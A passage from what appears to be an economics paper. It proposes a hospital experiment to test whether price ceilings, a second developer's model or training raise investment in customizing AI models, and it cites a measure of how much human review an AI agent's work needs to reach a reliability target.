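- a second developer's model, tested and ready to use
- training and engineers' time worth as much as the price ceiling
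- no change.

With about 63 hospitals in each arrangement, or around 250 in total, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between any two arrangements. The purchasing group would therefore have to be large, and the developer would have to agree to the price ceiling.

If the price ceiling increased fitted work but not portable work, that would be good evidence of hold-up. If only the second model had this effect, that would suggest hospitals worry more about losing access than about paying more. If the engineers' time increased both kinds of work and the price ceiling increased neither, lack of skill would be the better explanation. The experiment could not show how much more work society would want, because none of the arrangements makes a hospital pay for harm to outsiders.

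Hours worked are an incomplete measure because a hospital might spend them badly. *READY or Not* (2026) offers a way to measure results by estimating how much of an AI agent's work people must review for the agent and its reviewers together to reach a chosen level of reliability. In one comparison, two systems performed almost equally well on their own, but people had to review 39.2% of the cases for one and 29.6% for the other to reach the same 76% target. Among hospitals using the same model for similar patients, those with better filters and instructions should need less review to reach a given target.
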